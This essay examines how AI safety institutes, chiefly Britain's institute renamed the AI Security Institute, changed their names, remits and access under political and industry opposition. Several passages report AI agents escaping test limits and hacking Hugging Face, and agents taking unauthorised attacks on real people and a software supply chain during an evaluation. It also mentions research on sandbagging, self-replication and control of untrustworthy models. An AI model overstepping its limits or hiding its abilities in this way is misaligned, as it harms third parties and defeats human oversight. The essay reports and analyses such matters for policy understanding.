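# How AI safety institutions changed their names, aims and proposals under organized opposition

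## The institutions, their opponents and the possible causes of change

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and studies the harm they could do. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments soon set up their own. Lawmakers were meanwhile discussing rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Statutes often define these models by the computing power used to train them. Some proposals involved licensing, which requires a developer to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model. Others involved liability, which makes a developer legally responsible for harm its model causes or for failing to take reasonable care to prevent it.

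Much of this changed within three years. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) four months later and was renamed again in autumn 2026. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with liability provisions, and a year later signed SB 53, a transparency law that requires developers to publish safety policies and report incidents but leaves them free to release their models. Over the same years, companies, investors, campaign groups and officials worked to stop or weaken AI safety regulation. The term "organized opposition" covers all of them, whether or not they coordinated.

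Opposition to the institutions may not explain why they changed. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) saw a common direction in the two renamings and the titles of the international AI summits, away from testing for catastrophic risk before release as the main public concern. Yet they also wrote that "each shift has an independent cause". They made this remark in passing, in a paper about whether tests of a model's behaviour can support claims about its safety, so it is only a reason to examine each case more closely. Their wider argument suggests one way that independent causes could have the same effect. Developers want to release products fast, governments want their national industries to compete, and simple tests are easier to run than deep ones. These pressures can all favour lighter scrutiny without anyone coordinating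 them.

Causation could also run the other way. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of organizations that opposed climate action between 1990 and 2018, argues that such organizations form in reaction to state policy. A new law raises costs for some groups, disrupts the habits of others and gives all of them a specific target. If AI policy works the same way, the opposition grew partly because governments had founded institutes and drafted bills, and its growth would have coincided with any later changes to those institutes and bills, whether or not it caused them. A third possibility is that rising investment and rivalry between states both strengthened the opposition and changed government priorities.

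Two questions help to separate these possibilities: who made the decision, and did the substance of the body or bill change along with its label? The label is the name and stated purpose, and the substance is the budget, staff, powers, tests and publications.

### What an AI safety institute does

The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In practice this meant finding out what models could do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that their work, or at least their plans, centred on evaluations, which are sets of tasks that testers give a model to learn its abilities and behaviour. By May 2024 the UK institute had tested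 whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out sequences of actions in ways that people might struggle to control, and whether users could get past the models' safeguards. It also released its testing software, Inspect, as open source. By the autumn the US institute had published mostly plans, along with a draft guide on how developers should manage the misuse of their models.

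Besides this testing, the institutes' work includes research, standards and international cooperation. One line of British research concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe in a particular setting. A standard might specify how developers should run a test or where they should set a risk threshold. Institutes cooperated by agreeing to share methods and results. A government can therefore reshape an institute by dropping one of these activities and keeping the rest, and a change of name does not show which one it dropped.

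None of the three institutes had the power to forbid anything, so they could not block a model's release, nor could they order a developer to hand one over. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted that the UK institute "is not a regulator and will not make government policy". The institutes relied on developers agreeing to give them access. Araujo and colleagues thought that government status helped in these negotiations, since a company that refused might face stricter rules later. They also thought that having no such powers let the institutes stay small, avoid heavy procedure and keep out of some political fights.

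Those features left the institutes with little protection, because they depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models they tested and on their superiors in government. The UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US institute to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. A minister or secretary can rename such a unit without the legislature's approval. The two institutes also had very unequal resources. Araujo and colleagues put British funding at about £100 million until 2030 and American funding at $10 million for 2024 and 2025, with around a dozen staff.

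People who were not seeking less regulation also criticized the institutes. Araujo and colleagues collected criticisms that the institutes specialized too narrowly and might neglect innovation and competitiveness, or fairness and bias; duplicated the work of existing standards bodies; and were too close to the industry whose products they tested. These criticisms could have given a government reasons to change an institute's remit even if nobody had campaigned against the institute.

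### Safety and security

"Safety" and "security" overlap in everyday English, but engineers tend to keep them apart. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain the difference in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with the example of a message. Noise on the line may corrupt it. To detect this, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the recipient recomputes and compares. A checksum is useless against an enemy who alters the message, because the enemy can compute a new one to match. Detecting such tampering requires cryptography and a secret key. Lin and colleagues accordingly define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system may guard its records well but give biased advice.

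Public bodies have mostly used "safety" in a wider sense. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit, lists both "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks from frontier models. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also treats malicious use as a safety issue, as Lin and colleagues, who would prefer more precise terms, note with some regret.

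In the wide sense, safety means protection from harm of any origin, including the model itself. Security is the part that concerns hostile actors, such as a thief who copies a model, a gang that uses one for fraud or a state that uses one to prepare an attack. Governments usually define security more broadly than Lin and colleagues do, to include protecting the public from people who misuse AI as well as protecting AI systems from attack. On this reading, a move from "safety" to "security" narrows the subject rather than changing it, since the UK institute had already tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks when "safety" was still in its name.

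Harm without an enemy drops out. The main case is loss of control, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, hides its abilities during a test, or resists correction. Whether an institute keeps its researchers on loss of control is a fairly practical test of how much its work has changed. If it drops the word "safety" but keeps them there, its name has changed more than its work. If it transfers them to crime and cyber-attacks, both have changed. Projects are not always easy to classify, though. Lin and colleagues point out that a break-in can cause an accident, as when a hacker takes over a car, and that a flaw in a model's aims can give an attacker an opening. A project on models that sabotage their own operators could reasonably go under either heading.

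The boundary between safety and security also depends on language. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both, so someone reading a literal translation of the old and new British names might not notice the change. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes clearer terms for Chinese engineering, uses the British renaming as its example for this reason.

### The organized opposition

Investors were among the first to organize. Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, campaigned against SB 1047 in 2024. Trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobbied against it, and some AI developers also opposed it. Developers never formed a bloc, though, and a company might oppose one bill and support the next. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political action committees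 that spends money in American elections to support candidates who want light regulation of AI.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites Leading the Future as an example of present lobbying and predicts more of it. It argues that people who rise to lead AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect great personal rewards from its development. It also mentions a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site intended to discredit critics. These points concern the opposition's motives and means. Whether the lobbying changed a given bill or institute has to be shown case by case.

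The opponents had reasons as well as interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator without assuming that AI is harmless. Regulators can be captured, meaning that a regulated industry or another interest group bends the rules to its own advantage, even without corruption. Large AI firms might do this, but the paper treats other groups as the greater risk because technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. If AI can automate much of the work that educated people do, many groups will feel threatened, and a central regulator would give them all one place to apply pressure. A person can hold this view and still want public testing of dangerous models.

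Another argument concerned rivalry between states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines AI companies' submissions to the US government and finds that they linked competition with foreign rivals directly to domestic rules, which made leniency look like the patriotic choice. In the same submissions, Anthropic and OpenAI also asked for a security partnership with the government, in which federal agencies could assess powerful models quickly and share classified intelligence about threats. A company can evidently want both fewer obligations and a capable public testing body, provided that the body concentrates on national security. A move from "safety" to "security" might therefore please some companies even if they had not asked for it, and it might equally come from officials who had never read their submissions.

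From January 2025, the opposition also had members and allies in office. David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Vice President JD Vance warned foreign leaders in Paris that February against excessive regulation. An official above an institute in the government hierarchy can order changes that a lobbyist would have to persuade the institute's head to make.

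### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

Accommodation means that an institution or its backers choose to make concessions, either to placate opponents or to survive. An institute's director might propose a less provocative name to prevent a hostile minister from making a worse change. A bill's sponsor might remove the clause that opponents hate most. The AI safety institutes were plausible candidates for accommodation because they relied on voluntary access and had no statute to protect them. Accommodation is hard to prove because people who give way to pressure seldom write it down, and in public they usually present the new arrangement as an improvement.

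In imposed change, a superior orders the change regardless of what the institution wants. The head of the institute may learn of its new name on the day of the announcement. The institute has not adapted to its critics in such a case, but the critics may still have brought about the change. They could have persuaded the minister, helped to elect the president or taken the office themselves. It is often easy to document that a superior ordered the change. Whether the opposition influenced that superior needs separate evidence, which is usually much harder to find.

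A government may also reshape its AI bodies to suit its own economic or security policy, for example because it wants investment or fears foreign hackers. Araujo and colleagues noted in October 2024 that France had put innovation ahead of safety and had already turned the next AI Safety Summit into an "AI Action Summit". They suggested that a second wave of institutes might give more weight to innovation and benefits, which could appeal to developing countries, and they mentioned the debate in India. Part of the general shift was therefore visible before the American election of November 2024, which counts against the view that the new US administration started it. The French case is weaker evidence against business influence, because France had its own AI developer, Mistral, with an interest in light rules.

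Institutions may have changed because they learned from evidence, which is the explanation most flattering to everyone involved. Tests may show that one danger is nearer than expected and another more remote, or a first attempt at a law may prove unworkable, and officials adjust. Sometimes this is what happened. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that an appeal to evidence can itself be a tactic. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from earlier disputes over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries cast doubt on research to delay regulation until long after it was needed. It also objects that some recent calls for more evidence on AI came partly from authors with ties to industry. Those ties do not make the calls wrong, but they are a reason to ask which finding prompted a change, whether that finding existed when the change was made, and whether the people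 who asked for more evidence ever specified what would satisfy them.

Finally, the cause may be ordinary. Bills on every subject lose provisions before a vote. Lawyers warn that a state may not regulate something, or a communications office wants a better name. The UK institute had already had two earlier names in 2023, the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the Center for AI Safety remarked that its purpose had stayed the same throughout. A fourth name in under two years is weaker evidence of a political upheaval than a first new name after twenty years would be. But the removal of the word "safety" still needs explaining, since the November 2023 change had added it. Ordinary bargaining is also hard to distinguish from accommodation. A reasonable test is to count a particular concession as accommodation if it answered a demand of the organized opposition and the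 sponsor would otherwise have kept the clause.

Comparing these explanations fairly requires asking the same questions about every case. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asked the same six questions about six arrangements for governing AI, among them the UK institute, the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of AI companies. He published the grounds for his ratings so that others could dispute them. He also warned that six cases can suggest a pattern but cannot establish its cause, because institutions differ in several ways at once. The same limit applies to a handful of renamings and bills. The table lists the evidence to expect under each explanation.

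| Explanation | Timing | Who decided | Private drafts and testimony | Label and substance | Comparable bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Soon after an attack, or a threat to funds or votes | Leaders of the institute, or the sponsor of the bill | Drafts weigh how opponents will react | Label moves further than the work, or only the contested parts go | Bodies that faced no such pressure keep their names and aims |
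| Imposed change | After an election or a new appointment | A minister, president or head of department | Staff hear late, object or resign | Depends on the order; projects may stop abruptly | Other bodies under the same superior change as well |
| Economic or security policy | With a budget, growth plan or defence review, perhaps before any campaign | Cabinet or department, for several programmes at once | Papers discuss growth, jobs or hostile states | Money and posts move with the label | Governments with similar interests act alike, with or without a campaign |
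| Learning from evidence | After test results, an expert report or experience with a rule | Technical staff or an expert panel | Drafts cite the findings | Work changes where the findings bear on it | Bodies with the same evidence converge |
| Bargaining, legal limits or branding | With the legislative calendar or a reorganization | Legislators, lawyers or communications staff | Vote counts, legal advice, notes on wording | Bills shrink as other bills do; institutes carry on under new names | Similar changes occur in fields with no dispute over AI safety |

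Some columns are more useful than others. Timing is easy to establish but often fits several rows, especially in early 2025, when a new US administration, an international summit and heavy lobbying all fell within weeks of each other. Private papers best distinguish between the rows, but few become public. Comparable bodies are an imperfect control group because governments watch each other. An institute that faced no campaign at home might still change its name to stay on good terms with Washington.

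### Concepts from the study of movements and organizations

Sociologists call the organized opposition to a successful cause a countermovement. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996) that countermovements tend to appear when the original movement shows signs of success, its aims threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help the resistance. Each side then alters the other's opportunities, and a side that loses in one arena, such as a state legislature, may try another, such as Congress or the courts. AI policy roughly fits this account. Advocates of AI safety won a summit, two institutes and several bills in 2023 and 2024, the bills threatened costs for developers and investors, and the opponents' allies took office in 2025. The account also supports the suspicion that the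 institutions partly caused the opposition to them. The comparison is limited, however, because a venture capital firm with lobbyists differs from a mass movement with members.

Choosing between "safety" and "security" also means choosing a frame, a scheme through which people interpret events. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied frames about AI by combining a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main disputes they found was over whether to slow down or speed up AI development. They call such disputes framing contests, in which each group promotes the frame it prefers.

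*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) identifies four ways in which a movement brings its frame, or way of presenting an issue, into line with the views of the people it wants to reach. Frame bridging joins two separate but compatible concerns, for instance when an advocate presents loss of control over AI as a threat to national security. Amplification makes an existing value more vivid. Extension widens the frame to include matters the audience already cares about, such as fraud or child abuse. Transformation replaces the old meaning with a new one. Snow and colleagues wanted to explain why individuals join movements, so their scheme needs some adjustment for a government office. It is still useful because the same new name can result from bridging or from transformation. Work on loss of control should continue under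 the heading "security" if the new name was a bridge, and dwindle if it was a transformation.

Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) lists five ways organizations respond to outside pressure, from the most passive to the most active. In acquiescence the organization complies. In compromise it meets some demands and bargains over others. Avoidance includes concealment, as when an office adopts the approved vocabulary and shields its staff from the consequences. Defiance is open refusal, and manipulation is an attempt to change the demands or win over the people who make them. Oliver expected organizations to comply more readily when they depend heavily on the source of the pressure, and less readily when different groups make conflicting demands. A safety institute faces both conditions, because a minister controls its budget while companies, researchers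 and foreign partners want different things from it. Accommodation includes acquiescence, compromise and some forms of avoidance. Imposed change falls largely outside the scheme, which assumes that the organization has some choice.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) had earlier described behaviour similar to the avoidance that Oliver describes. They asked why so many organizations have official structures that bear little relation to their employees' daily work. They argued that organizations adopt the offices, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources and improves the chance of survival, even when the procedures make the work less efficient, as they often do. The organization then leaves a gap between its formal structure and its daily activity, avoids close inspection, and relies on everyone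 to assume in good faith that things are in order.

Applied to a renaming, the idea is that an office can satisfy people who dislike "safety" by dropping the word from its name while the same staff run the same tests. Meyer and Rowan wrote about organizations that adopt approved forms, so applying their argument to an office that drops a disapproved word extends it. Conversely, an institute may keep "safety" in its name, which pleases its supporters, while its budget for testing shrinks.

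### How a piece of evidence shifts the odds

Most findings in these cases fit more than one explanation, so it helps to ask how much better they fit one than another. The prior odds express how much more likely one explanation seems than its rival before the new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding that evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the chance of finding it if the rival is true.

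new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented case, a country renames its AI safety institute the AI Resilience Office three months after investors begin a campaign against it. An observer considers two explanations, accommodation of the investors and the government's own security policy, and gives accommodation prior odds of 3 to 1, or 75% against 25% if no other explanation is possible. A journalist then obtains a memo in which the defence ministry proposed the new name six months before the campaign started. The observer puts the chance of such a memo coming to light at 40% if security policy was the cause, and at perhaps 5% if accommodation was, since ministries sometimes propose names that nobody acts on. The likelihood ratio for accommodation is 5/40, or 1/8, so the new odds are 3 × 1/8 = 3/8, and the probability of accommodation falls from 75% to about 27%.

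Suppose the observer next learns that the budget for testing did not change. If an unchanged budget has a 70% chance under accommodation and a 50% chance under security policy, this is only weak evidence that the concession was cosmetic. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so the odds of accommodation rise from 0.375 to 0.525, and its probability rises to about 34%. The calculation assumes that the two findings are independent under each explanation. If the memo had also promised to protect the budget, the observer would be counting some of the same information twice.

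By the same rule, when a renaming coincides with growing opposition, that is only weak evidence that the opposition caused it. If the opposition grew throughout a three-year period, a renaming on any date in that period would have coincided with its growth, whatever the reason for the new name. The chance of the coincidence is close to 100% under both explanations, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A closer match would be stronger evidence, for example if opponents had asked for a particular wording and the government used it a week later.

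The percentages are judgements, and another observer could choose different ones. But writing them down lets two people who disagree about a case see whether they differ over the starting odds or over the memo. The calculation compares only two explanations. If the memo were signed by a newly appointed minister who had ordered the change, the calculation would also need odds for imposed change.

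## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded the institute fifteen months earlier. Kyle's Labour government replaced Sunak's in July 2024, so the institute already answered to ministers with their own plans.

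### The mandates of 2023 and 2025

Sunak's government gave the institute a very broad remit. The launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding document set out four areas for testing. The first was dual-use capabilities, which could help an attacker with, for instance, cybercrime or biological weapons. The second was societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. The third was system safety and security, which covered the safeguards on models and the ways people break them. The fourth was loss of control, including a model's ability to copy itself. The government also wrote that "AI safety and security are in scope".

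Officials at the time used "safety" broadly. Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, told a House of Commons committee about sessions on bias and discrimination at the Bletchley summit. When the chair suggested that these were "dimensions of safety", he agreed and added electoral interference and misinformation.

The 2025 announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was narrower. It listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but did not mention loss of control. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also assess frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

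Kyle nevertheless said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". This is hard to reconcile with adding a new team and excluding bias, unless the institute had never done much about bias.

### Kyle's letter to Parliament

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He gave several reasons, which do not all support the same explanation. One was that the name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he went further, describing these as the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". On this account, the government was only correcting a misleading label. Kyle also wrote that the change met "public expectations of an organisation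 like the Institute", for which he offered no evidence, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months.

The letter also shows that the decision was made by Kyle, the minister whose department includes the institute. He wrote in the statement that he was renaming it. He told Onwurah that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and had launched the criminal misuse team. He did not say whether the institute's leaders had asked for any of these changes.

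Near the end of the letter, Kyle returned to loss of control. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, he told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that they were too risky for the country to ignore. He was therefore using "security" broadly enough to include dangers that involve no human enemy, which Snow and colleagues would call frame bridging.

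Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit but moved bias elsewhere in his department, to a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and to work on AI assurance, which checks whether AI systems are trustworthy. Rachovitsa notes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the report Kyle cited classes both risks as malfunctions. Kyle's division thus separated the dangers he considered most serious from the rest, and only partly followed the engineers' distinction between attack and accident.

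### The case for American influence

The announcement came three days after the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance had disparaged worries about safety and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. Meyer (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the new mission appeared to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, also describes a British shift towards the new American priorities. Axios reported the renaming alongside the change in American policy but did not claim that one caused the other.

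The explanation that American pressure led to the renaming is an inference from timing and vocabulary. Neither Meyer nor Rachovitsa names an official or cites a document that supports it, and Kyle mentioned no such pressure in his letter or his statement.

The timing is weaker evidence of American influence. Vance's speech is an unlikely trigger, because a new team shared with the Home Office and a role for the defence laboratory probably took longer to arrange than the three days between the speech and the renaming. Ministers could still have been preparing since Trump's election in November 2024 to please his administration, but by the time of the renaming they had also had seven months in office to develop a policy of their own.

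The government promised that the institute would stay out of bias and freedom of speech, although none of the four test areas of 2023 had mentioned freedom of speech. American conservatives had long accused people who worked on AI bias and misinformation of censorship, and an executive order that Rachovitsa quotes called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The promise would have reassured the officials who wrote that order. It might also have been meant for British critics of online regulation, who made similar complaints. Kyle praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously", but said that Britain needed to scrutinise all models, whatever their origin. The institute later tested Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and, jointly with its American counterpart, Kimi K3.

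### The delayed AI bill

There is better evidence that Washington influenced a British AI bill, which mattered more to the institute's powers than its name did. Observers had expected Labour to introduce the bill soon after the July 2024 election. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, it would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing. The institute would no longer have depended on the companies' goodwill. Computing reported that the government repeatedly delayed the bill because it feared a backlash from the new American administration, then put it off until at least the summer of 2025.

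TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cites anonymous Labour sources who told the Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration. Onwurah asked whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk explained the bill's absence. The anonymous sources may have had their own reasons to blame Washington, but they spoke directly about motive, which nobody has done for the renaming. If they were right, the government accommodated the Trump administration by giving up, at least for a time, a power it had intended to create.

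Ministers later had other reasons for delay as well. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* reported that they had postponed the legislation again, to a parliamentary session that would probably begin after May 2026, because they now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Artists had protested against the government's copyright plans.

The bill's history makes American influence on the renaming somewhat more likely, because it suggests that ministers were thinking about Trump's reaction at about the same time. This is limited evidence, though, because ministers had much less reason to seek Washington's approval for the name of a British office than for a duty to hand over models, which would have burdened American companies.

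Testing remained voluntary. In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked for a review of the voluntary approach, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The institute's work had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. The minister replied that existing law already covered a number of these and that conversations about further policy were continuing. In September, after several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

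Narayan took a firmer public position in October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government pledged to consider changes to a cyber security bill that would protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks. The government included loss of control among these risks, twenty months after leaving it out of the Munich announcement. The institute gained no new authority. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observed in November that it still could not compel a company to share a model and that only legislation would change this.

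### Growth, security policy and test results

Labour had its own reasons for changing the institute. The government had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and presented the renaming as a way to raise public confidence in AI, speed up its adoption and so promote economic growth. Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

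Labour's growth agenda is a better explanation for keeping the institute than for renaming it. Sunak's government had made much the same argument under the old name in 2023, writing that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" by making advanced AI safer. Perhaps by 2025 "safety" had come to suggest holding AI back, while "security" sounded like something a growing industry needs. That would fit Kyle's rhetoric, but he did not give Parliament that explanation.

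Domestic security policy fits the details more closely. Labour called national security a pillar of its programme, Kyle announced the change at a security conference, and the Home Office and the defence laboratory were both involved. Earlier that month the government had announced a ban on AI tools optimised for making images of child sexual abuse, and the criminal misuse team would support that ban. The government also involved several departments and created a new team alongside the new name, as one would expect if it was carrying out its own policy.

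Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had chaired the institute and its predecessor since 2023, supported Kyle's claim of continuity, saying "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Meyer disputed this, pointing out that Sunak had asked the institute to examine societal harms and that it had invited grant applications on them. But Bhatti, a critic with very different aims, agreed with Hogarth. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, Bhatti wrote that the focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks".

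The institute's publications mostly support Hogarth and Bhatti. The posts in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* from before February 2025 deal with tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards, safety cases and software, and none has a title about bias or discrimination. Titles are a crude measure, since a post on general methods may include a test for bias. In October 2024 the institute also offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI's wider effects. Hogarth was roughly right about where the effort went, but he left out a quarter of the official list of test areas. He also didn't explain why the government changed the name when it did, since it could have done so at any time since 2023 if the institute had always worked on security.

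Kyle's claim about rising capabilities has some support. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The report came out in December 2025, too late for Kyle to have relied on it. He may have seen earlier results, though, because the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. Such findings are a good reason to hire more people to test cyber capabilities, but they are irrelevant to whether a public body should also examine bias. Learning from evidence therefore explains the institute's added security work better than it explains the loss of its work on bias.

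On balance, the evidence suggests that a minister imposed the change in line with the government's own security policy, and that the institute's chair welcomed it. A wish to avoid trouble with Washington may well have influenced the wording, especially on free speech.

### The institute's work since the renaming

The institute's funding and staff both grew. The June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years, gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, well above the £100 million or so that Araujo and colleagues had reported. By May 2026 its government backing came to £360 million, many times the budget of its American counterpart, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. These sums cover different periods, so they show growth but not its annual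 rate. The institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024) and roughly 100 employees in May 2026, though the second figure may include people who do no research.

Work on loss of control continued too. On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the announcement in Munich, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In the following months it released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself without help, and ControlArena, software for experiments on controlling an untrustworthy model. It also compared ten methods of detecting when a model hides its abilities during a test, known as sandbagging. In April 2026 it reported on whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research.

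The institute also funds such research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. The institute's later work proved Meyer wrong. He had written on the day of the renaming that the institute no longer appeared to focus on "AI running amok", which was a reasonable conclusion to draw from the renaming announcement.

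In 2026 an accident at the institute showed how hard it is to separate the study of criminal misuse from the study of models that exceed their instructions. During a routine cyber evaluation, intended to test what criminals might do with a model, AI agents took sustained action that nobody had authorised, directed at real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and in October published a study of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an attack on a software supply chain, the shared components that other programs depend on.

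The institute has continued some of its work on social effects. Its blog's "Human Influence" category has one post from before the renaming and four from after it. One of these presented a large study, published in *Science* in December 2025, of what makes conversational AI persuasive. Others dealt with voters' use of chatbots for information and with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The institute also ran a pilot study of AI and productivity at work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence and autonomous behaviour as areas of testing, along with cyber security, biology and chemistry. Work on manipulation and political persuasion, which the 2023 mandate had listed under societal impacts, therefore continued, but bias and discrimination are still absent from the titles.

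The criminal misuse team expanded the institute's work. The institute has since published a method for measuring how much models can help with fraud and cybercrime, and has described how it works with government and outside experts to combat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

### Access to new models

For more than a year after the renaming, the institute's access to AI models seemed secure. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement. The following week, two British ministers warned companies about the new generation of models in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

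On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

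The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The British government confirmed on 12 October that evaluations of the latest models were under way, after work with developers and the US government.

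This is the best-documented case of American pressure on the institute, and it came nineteen months after the renaming. The new name did not prevent it, and the White House cited security as its reason. A legal duty to submit models, like the one in the delayed bill, might have put Anthropic and OpenAI in a difficult position between two governments, but it would at least have given the institute a legal claim to access.

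### Critics and public accountability

Some critics objected to what the institute had dropped. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Kyle did not tell Onwurah that anyone else would take over testing frontier models for discrimination before release. The government could point to work on bias elsewhere in his department, but a competition that funds remedies for discrimination is not a substitute for having experts test the models.

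The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, was more worried about the work that would remain. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the dangers of AI in defence. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to these systems being declared safe before they were ready. She called for evaluations insulated from industry partnerships on the same day the government announced its agreement with Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's record partly answers her concern, since by May 2026 its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. But it still depends on the companies, which do not tell its researchers how they train their systems.

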